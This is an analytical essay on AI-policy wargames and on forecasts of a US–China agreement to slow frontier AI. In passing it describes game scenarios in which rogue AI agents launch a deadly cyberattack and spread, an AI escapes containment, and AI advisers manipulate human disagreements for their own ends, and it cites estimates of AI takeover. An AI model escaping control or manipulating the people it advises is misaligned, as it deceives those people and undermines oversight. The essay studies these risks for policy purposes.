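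Each turn represents two years. A team can take two policy actions, which may be anything its players think of, and chooses which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for money and for diplomatic, military and cyber power. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

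Players could propose any treaty they liked, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they agreed to slow or share the development of the most advanced AI in only a "few games", without giving a count. Cheating was common even in those games. After teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in private whether it will comply, and makes cheating harder if the parties have put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI resources cheats.

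That sounds worse than it is, because any one of the four parties can break the treaty. If each team had a 30 percent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 76 percent of games. With two parties, the figure would be 51 percent. Plan A needs only two governments to comply, provided that each can control its own companies. In the game, the American government often couldn't. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

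The two governments often began serious negotiations only near the end of an AI race, and under that pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they did reach a hurried deal, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the other from getting the most advanced AI first.

After watching this happen repeatedly, the facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires a promise that each country will keep its own system of government, whoever wins. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if China had made such a promise. But they ask what would hold the winner to its word, which is the most extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. They propose building safeguards into the AI systems themselves and letting the other side check them. This would require the two governments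 to cooperate on their most sensitive technology while they were still developing it.

In games that ended better, players had usually started acting much earlier. They recognised the danger, built trust over years of game time and signed treaties with strict verification. Some paused development before anyone reached the most advanced level of AI, to check whether it was safe. Good outcomes almost always needed competitors to coordinate in some way. Even when everyone kept a treaty, the facilitator typically rolled a die to decide how the game ended.

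No team that could deploy the most advanced AI held back because of safety fears, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Many of these players worked on AI risk or were training to. This is a bad sign for the pause at expert-level AI in *AI 2040*, because a pause that late looks more like holding back deployment, which no team did, than like the earlier pauses that some teams managed.

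American elections also disrupted deals. They come every four years of game time, and the facilitator settles them with dice. Deals usually suffered when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, because other governments could no longer rely on the previous president's promises. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the outlook for responsible development was not good. AI decided a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end. *AI 2040* has AI dominate the 2028 election. The games are weak evidence against that, since the last of them took place two years before the incidents of 2026.

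Governments that acted strongly on AI safety early in a game sometimes lost interest in later turns. This supports the worry that modest early steps will satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more.

### American officials in a two-hour crisis

RAND's exercises are shorter and usually deal with one crisis. In its Day After AGI series, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis that changes halfway through, usually for the worse. In most of the exercises described here, they act as senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds.

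In the published accounts, no player represents the Chinese government, so players can recommend a deal with China but can't find out whether China would accept it. The exercises therefore mainly provide evidence about whether the US would be willing to make a deal. If Kokotajlo is right, American reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than Chinese reluctance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

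The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do for whoever got it first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. These disagreements shift the bargaining range in the earlier model.

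The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the company's claim was true and whether an early lead would last. That may be the most practical result of the exercise, because officials in a real crisis would have the same disagreement and little time to settle it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a second scenario, which began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and transport across the country. The researchers ran it four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, including everyone in the fourth group, and the others were analysts. At first the players didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control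 had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

What the players wanted to do abroad depended on who they thought the attacker was. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to preempt any Chinese move in places like the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a terrorist group, they wanted China in a broad coalition against it. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China over Taiwan and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

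*AI 2040* relies on frightening incidents to move Washington towards a deal. In this exercise, such an incident could just as easily have started a confrontation with the country that would have to agree to the deal. The outcome depended on how fast investigators could identify the attacker and who they suspected in the meantime.

Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups said cooperation with China was vital. They wished somebody had set up a back channel beforehand. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose, but it would have to work during the first few days, when American officials might still suspect China.

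An AI disaster may not lead people to favor limits on AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) took 119 people, including senior government officials, through ten exercises in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it was more useful to restrict AI models or to target the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better monitoring for new diseases. These are sensible reactions to a pandemic, but none requires a treaty on frontier AI.

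### One worried government at a time

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, and did so while writing *AI 2027*. According to a participant in two later games, one government in each was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than its real counterpart is likely to be.

In the first game, that government was the American one, as in Plan A. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second game, it was the Chinese government, which regarded both an AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable, and the AIs won easily. The other players tried to act as the companies, Europe and other parties really would, and another person played the AIs, whose goals were partly drawn at random.

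The participant attributed the difference to leverage. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could go back to winning the race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear losing control.

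This fits the earlier bargaining model, in which the leader's fear of a race does more than the follower's to make a deal possible. In the model, the range of acceptable terms was very narrow when only China was worried. If the United States saw no danger at all in racing, no terms would be acceptable to both sides, though only by a small margin.

Two games are very little evidence. If it made no difference which country was worried and each game were a coin toss, this pair of results would still come up one time in four. The games may also have differed in other ways, such as the players' skill and the goals the AIs drew.

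The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or build a coalition. This one defeat therefore doesn't show that Chinese initiatives are hopeless. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. In a longer game, a worried China might do quite well, for instance by supporting American politicians and scientists who already want a slowdown.

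In the second game, the AIs were very persuasive, which is another problem a treaty would have to deal with. Once the AIs were capable enough, everyone with any influence needed an AI adviser, and the AIs then used disagreements among the humans for their own ends. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If they are, it would be better for negotiators to reach an agreement before they depend on AI advice. The diplomats in *AI 2027* fail to do this.

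### What the rules decide for the players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed Intelligence Rising, ran it and then wrote the study, and that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Some of the players' choices can be separated from what the rules determined.

| Result in Intelligence Rising | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players supplied |
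|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Governments mostly acted late |
| China takes over its companies more easily | An American attempt faces an extra test for opposition in Congress or the courts | The decision to try |
| Parties break agreements | A private question about whether each will comply | The decision to cheat |
| Elections upset American policy | An election every four years, settled by dice | How the new president behaves |
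| Nobody delays deployment at the end | Separate victory conditions for each team | The refusal to wait, even when offered the choice |

Cheating and the refusal to wait are the most informative results, because players had a real alternative each time. The results about Chinese and American companies are closer to assumptions, which may well be true but which the game can't confirm.

The players were not a representative sample. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of the field, and five took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. Such people should find it easier than most to agree on a slowdown, so their failure to do so is rather discouraging. On the other hand, the game is partly meant to make players aware of the danger of a race, and players given victory conditions in a game about a race may race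 because they think that is the point.

Players from Europe and North America also had to imagine how Chinese leaders think. They tended to play China as steady and careful about safety, and the facilitators note that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so some of the trouble Republican presidents caused in the game may come from how players imagined Republicans.

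Games also compress time and simplify domestic politics. Players have to fit two years of diplomacy into part of an afternoon, which makes careful agreements on inspection harder to reach than in real life. But other commitments are easier to make, because two or three players can commit a whole country in one sentence. They don't have to persuade a Senate or face lawsuits from companies unless the facilitator adds a test for that. Nobody knows whether these effects together make agreements more or less common in games than they would be in reality.

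Many games leave hardly any record. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, and for others they relied largely on memory. The three RAND reports described here cover 20 runs out of hundreds. If organisers and players write more about dramatic games than dull ones, wars and sudden betrayals will be overrepresented in the record.

### Obstacles and odds

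Some research suggests that role-play can predict what people will do. In a 2002 experiment, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green disguised six real conflicts, including a pay dispute. People who only read the descriptions predicted the outcome correctly 28 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent, and groups who acted out the roles 64 percent. Acting out a conflict seems to make people respond to each other in ways that are hard to predict just by thinking about it.

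However, Green's conflicts were small and had already ended, so he could check the predictions against what happened. He also had 158 role-play predictions, about 26 for each conflict. No one can check a game about superintelligence in this way, and the main parties would be governments with secrets, armies and elections. His results are a good reason to run more AI games, but they don't show that an agreement which fails in most games would fail in reality.

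The exercises are better at finding obstacles. A single game can show that a plan has a gap. In September 1964 senior American officials took part in Sigma II, a Vietnam War game in which bombing North Vietnam didn't make it give in. The game couldn't show how likely that was, but it gave the officials a strong reason to ask what they would do if bombing failed. The United States began sustained bombing the following March anyway. Girven makes a similarly modest claim for RAND's series, describing its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

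Even a striking result from many games can't be converted into real-world odds. If none of 43 groups delays deployment, the true rate among similar groups playing by the same rules could still be as high as about 7 percent, by the usual statistical reasoning. That limit doesn't apply to a president who has had months of briefings and will face the consequences. A forecaster could reasonably lower the odds of a last-minute pause after reading the study, but by how much is a matter of judgement.

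Better games could narrow the uncertainty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a classification of policy games by the wargame researcher Elizabeth Bartels, in which one type changes the players' circumstances and compares what they do. The AI Futures Project's two games are a small version of this. Organisers would need roughly 40 games of each kind, with the same starting date and comparable players, to distinguish an 80 percent success rate with a worried American government from a 50 percent rate with a worried Chinese government. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games. RAND's two-hour format would be much quicker, but it would need a second team with the authority to refuse on China's behalf, preferably former Chinese officials or people who have worked with Chinese officials.

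## How forecasters rate the chances of an agreement

Game results can't be turned into odds, but several people have estimated the chance of an agreement. Their estimates look inconsistent, mostly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

### What the published odds refer to

*AI 2040* gives odds for its own recommendation, Plan A, in a supplement that compares the plans. According to Hamamoto, who read the supplement on 4 October 2026, five of the six authors gave estimates, ranging from 3 to 15 percent. Friedman cites the same range. These figures are the lowest and highest of five people's best guesses, so they don't mean that any of the five is sure the true chance is below 15 percent.

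The summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 27 and 28 July, gives a 5 to 20 percent chance of "Plan A (or something like it)". The words in brackets may explain much of the difference, because they arguably cover a verified slowdown in which companies kept their research secret, which would not be Plan A itself. The interview also took place after the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some of the authors' minds.

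The AI employees' letter, which Kokotajlo had welcomed, seems to have changed his estimates, since he then raised his chance for Plan A to 18 percent and cut his chance for Plan D, the race. The new figures come from his interviewer at Lawfare, and Kokotajlo neither disputed nor explained them. The letter explains the cut better than the rise.

In October the supplement's highest figure for Plan A was still below 18 percent, so the 3–15 percent range seems to leave out his revision.

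| Figure | What it is the chance of | Whose estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–15 percent | Plan A happens | Five *AI 2040* authors | Supplement as of 4 October 2026 |
| 5–20 percent | Plan A or something like it happens | The authors, according to 80,000 Hours | Late July 2026 |
| 18 percent, up from 15 | Plan A happens | Kokotajlo | 3 August 2026 |
| About 15 percent | Total catastrophe, if Plan A happens | Kokotajlo | Late July 2026 |
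| 19–30 percent | AI takeover, if the US attempts Plan A | The authors individually | Supplement as of 4 October 2026 |
| 42 percent | A great future, if the US attempts Plan A from early 2029 | Lifland | Supplement as of 4 October 2026 |

The last three figures assume that Plan A is already under way, and readers can easily mistake them for the chance that it happens. Hamamoto first reported the 42 percent as the team's estimated chance of success and later corrected himself. If Plan A had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that it both happened and led to a great future would be about 4 percent.

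Kokotajlo's 15 percent for catastrophe is lower than any author's figure for AI takeover under Plan A, although he is one of the authors. The takeover figures may include more cases in which the plan is carried out badly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment research would probably succeed if governments carried out Plan A "really well", but that, all things considered, he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem in time.

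Each of these estimates leaves out some far-reaching agreements. The supplement counts Plan S, the full halt, under "Other", although a halt would also need both governments to sign an agreement and carry out inspections. The chance of some far-reaching agreement is therefore higher than the chance of Plan A, perhaps much higher for someone who expects voters to demand a halt.

Kokotajlo's 18 percent is harder to interpret because he sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If only the president who takes office in January 2029 could make the deal, and only before that automation, Kokotajlo would have to give a deal a 36 percent chance in the half of cases where automation comes later. He has not published an estimate that high, so he presumably thinks a deal could also come earlier than in the scenario, or after automation.

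He also gave 80,000 Hours a rough count from the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. The team has run about 100, most of which began a few months before AI could automate AI research. About four ended with an international agreement that had closed most data centres and aimed to restart AI development slowly and openly, much as in Plan A. The players in those games made the agreement because an AI had escaped and had not been contained. Other games may also have included deals. A rate of 4 percent would fall within the authors' range, but the players had only months to reach an agreement, while the authors' odds allow years.

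### A workshop on a government-led project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is a good model for this kind of forecast, although its subject isn't an agreement. In a three-hour online workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that the US government would lead the project that first builds a very powerful AI. That outcome is closer to Plan B, in which the president merges the companies' work, than to a deal with China. But forecasting a deal involves similar difficulties, because the event in the workshop also had no close precedent and its date depended on the technology.

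Under the organisers' definition of the event, the AI had to speed up research on algorithms tenfold. In principle, judges could test this by comparing ten weeks of work by unaided teams with one week of work by teams using the AI. The project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. A law that made a company hand over a copy would not be enough. The estimates assumed that someone in the United States would be first to develop such an AI, by the end of 2035.

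The average estimate was 34 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Participants also estimated five forms that the project might take:

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The government leads several laboratories together | 14 percent |
| One private contractor builds the system | 9 percent |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4 percent |
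| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4 percent |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3 percent |

These add up to 34 percent. Participants gave the total separately, so the sum is a useful check on their answers. The parts matched the total exactly for seven of the eleven participants and differed from it by more than a percentage point for only one.

Each participant first gave estimates and reasons in private, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organisers then showed them data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five overlapping groups. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the past AI developments. Giving all five groups equal weight produced an estimate of 59 percent. The participants' final estimates were far lower. Their reasons for doubt included tight budgets, a political preference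 for private companies, and the possibility that AI would advance too quickly for the government to organise a project.

The participants were very unsure, with 90 percent confidence intervals that ran, on average, from 11 to 61 percent. They barely changed their estimates during the workshop, so the history and the discussion did little to settle their disagreements. They may have known the arguments already, or three hours may have been too short. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a much lower figure at the time, 13 percent, but its question was whether a "government project" would develop "transformative AI", which is a different event.

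### Asking the question about an agreement

A forecast of a US–China agreement would need equally careful wording, because definitions of "agreement" differ so much. Even a question about a signed treaty might exclude Plan A, which Kokotajlo expects to look more like a wartime alliance.

A better question might be whether, by the end of 2032, the United States and China will have an agreement in force that limits frontier training and lets each inspect the other's data centres. Forecasters would also need to know how the question resolves if somebody builds superintelligence first. They could then divide the total probability among types of agreement that don't overlap, such as a verified slowdown, a full halt and a narrower cap on large training runs.

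Choosing historical cases would be harder for a treaty forecast than it was for the workshop, which could start from completed innovations because it assumed that somebody would build the AI. Forecasters can't assume that anyone will sign a treaty. If they listed only the arms-control treaties that rivals signed, they would leave out failures such as the Baruch Plan and make an agreement look too likely. A fair list would include every serious proposal.

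Kokotajlo doubts that political experts can help much. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington are good at judging what is politically feasible now but "not at all good" at predicting what will be feasible after AI has transformed things for a few years. Politicians have often made decisions that nobody would have believed two years earlier. This uncertainty is a good reason not to put the chance of a deal at zero, but it also applies to his own estimate of 18 percent.

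### Why multiplying steps can give too low a figure

Another way to estimate the chance of an agreement is to multiply the probabilities of the steps described at the start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that leaders want a deal, a 40 percent chance that they then agree on terms, and a 50 percent chance that they can then verify it. Together these give a 10 percent chance of a verifiable agreement. The AI Futures Project's breakdown estimate implies a 52 percent chance that an agreement lasts ten years, so the chance of reaching one that lasts that long is about 5 percent.

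The arithmetic is correct, but people often forget that each figure should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. A forecaster who pictures today's governments when estimating whether the two countries could agree on terms will give too low an answer, because leaders who already want a deal are more likely to find terms and pay for inspection equipment.

A frightening incident shows how large the error can be. Suppose the chance of such an incident is 40 percent, and that it would improve the chances of all three steps:

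| | Incident | No incident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders want a deal | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| They could agree on terms | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They could verify it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The averages for the three steps are the same as before, but the chance of all three happening is 21 percent, more than double the 10 percent you get by multiplying the averages. Almost all of that 21 percent comes from the case in which the incident happens.

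Small underestimates also compound. If each of four steps has a 0.8 chance and a forecaster writes 0.7 to be safe, the estimate for all four falls from 41 to 24 percent. More steps make this worse, because people seldom write 0.98 even when a step is nearly certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A chain of steps also describes only one route. A forecaster who multiplies the steps to a negotiated slowdown still has to add the chance of other routes, such as the United States regulating its own companies and China later matching the rules.

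Dividing an event into alternative forms tends to raise the total estimate, because people think of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked and give each a few percent. That is why the workshop's check on its five forms was worthwhile. A forecaster could estimate the chance of an agreement as a whole, then by steps, then by alternative forms, and look for the reason if the answers differ widely.

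### What one percentage point is worth

A low chance of adoption doesn't by itself show that a plan is a bad use of effort. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without a deal and 15 percent with one. If *a* is the chance of a deal, the total risk is:

0.15*a* + 0.50(1 − *a*) = 0.50 − 0.35*a*

Raising the chance of a deal from 10 to 11 percent cuts the total risk from 46.5 to 46.15 percent, a drop of 0.35 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people in the world, that drop would save about 28 million lives on average. Each added point yields the same gain whether the chance of a deal starts at 3 percent or 30 percent. A campaign's value depends on how far it can raise that chance and how much safer the deal would make the world.

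The gain is smaller if the deal may break down. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if the deal lasts but returns to 50 percent if it breaks down, and the chance of a breakdown is 48 percent. The average risk with a deal is then about 32 percent, and each percentage point added to the chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 0.18 points. A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than having no deal, because of the compute built in the meantime. In this example, the deal would have no benefit if the risk after a breakdown reached 88 percent.

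Someone who sees little danger in AI gets a very different result. If a deal would cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1 percent, each percentage point added to the chance of adoption lowers the risk by 0.01 points, and the downsides of slowing down could easily outweigh that. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, accepts this on TheZvi and says people who disagree with him should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

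The value of a campaign also depends on which course the deal would replace. By Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk of takeover by 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for moving it to Plan C+ (a modest slowdown through domestic regulation). A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do more good if the same effort moved at least two and a half times as much probability, which is quite possible because domestic regulation needs only one government's consent.

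Greenblatt's estimates make avoiding Plan D even more important. According to Hamamoto, he puts the risk of takeover at 45 percent under Plan D and about 20 percent under Plan C, while none of the authors puts it below 19 percent under Plan A. If those figures are comparable, replacing the race with a short slowdown would lower Greenblatt's estimate by about 25 points, but a deal with China would lower it hardly any further. They may not be comparable, because the authors made some of the estimates under looser assumptions. In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk at only 7 percent under his own version of Plan A, which would make a deal considerably more valuable.

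### Whether to promote an unlikely plan

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but expects something else to happen. In its launch post, it called the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Greenblatt, in a comment quoted on TheZvi, says the plan isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, writes on the same page that he first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had. Tyler John, who works on verification, had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans". Hobbhahn's point is a reply to people who reject the plan without offering another way to reach the same goal, but it doesn't show that a less ambitious goal would be a worse use of effort.

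On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that Plan A is supposed to serve as a "floor" for judging other proposals, even if it is never adopted. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job-training programme, voters can ask where the proposal is supposed to lead and whether that would be as good as Plan A. This is reasonable as long as they also ask how likely each plan is to succeed. Otherwise, an ideal version of Plan A will look better than almost anything Congress might pass.

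The main practical objection to Plan A is that it may take time and attention from measures that are more likely to be adopted. The measures Friedman considers worthwhile include common tests for catastrophic capabilities, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and easing export controls under agreed conditions. He also supports verification research and stronger domestic regulatory capacity.

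Much of the authors' recent work would advance the same measures. Hamamoto reports that their September summary for policymakers recommends transparency, more AI expertise in government, tracking of compute and research on verification. In August they had published options for domestic rules, including one that would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo called for more transparency and asked that companies move compute away from AI research. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their compute on such research, and suggested about 10 percent instead. These measures could be useful whether or not China signs an agreement, so the conflict over effort is smaller than the objection suggests. The two sides do differ on export controls, which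 the authors want Washington to enforce and Friedman would partly relax in return for concessions.

The plan's stranger parts could still make the modest measures harder to pass by damaging the authors' credibility. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who doubts that any realistic scenario has the economy growing by 50 percent in a year. Hamamoto remarks that once one number looks implausible, the rest of the argument starts to look shaky too. A senator who finds the idea of data centres in Mongolia ridiculous may not go on to consider chip tracking. The authors could reduce this problem by presenting the near-term measures separately, as their summary begins to do.

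### Whether publishing a scenario changes the odds

A published forecast about AI can affect the event it predicts, because it can reach people with power. 80,000 Hours says that millions of people read the scenario *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which overconfident claims about a coming American project lead other countries to start their own and set off an arms race. Predictions about an agreement could also fulfill themselves, whether they are hopeful or pessimistic. Mowshowitz's list of common objections to Plan A includes both that America would never do it and that China would never do it. If each government believes this about the other, neither has much reason to propose a deal, even if both would have accepted one. A public plan with detailed terms lets them discuss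 a deal without either having to make the first offer. Odds of 3 to 15 percent could discourage them again, especially when all five authors rate the race as the most likely course. Hiding those odds would be worse, because policymakers need to know when to prepare a fallback.

The effect of *AI 2040* so far is hard to judge. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the employees' letter came after the scenario, but the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month and could by itself explain the letter. The scenario could also do harm if, as Ngo fears, it strengthens the idea of a race with China. By Lifland's estimates, if a scenario moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A but more than about 2.4 points from domestic regulation to an all-out race, it would increase the overall risk of takeover.
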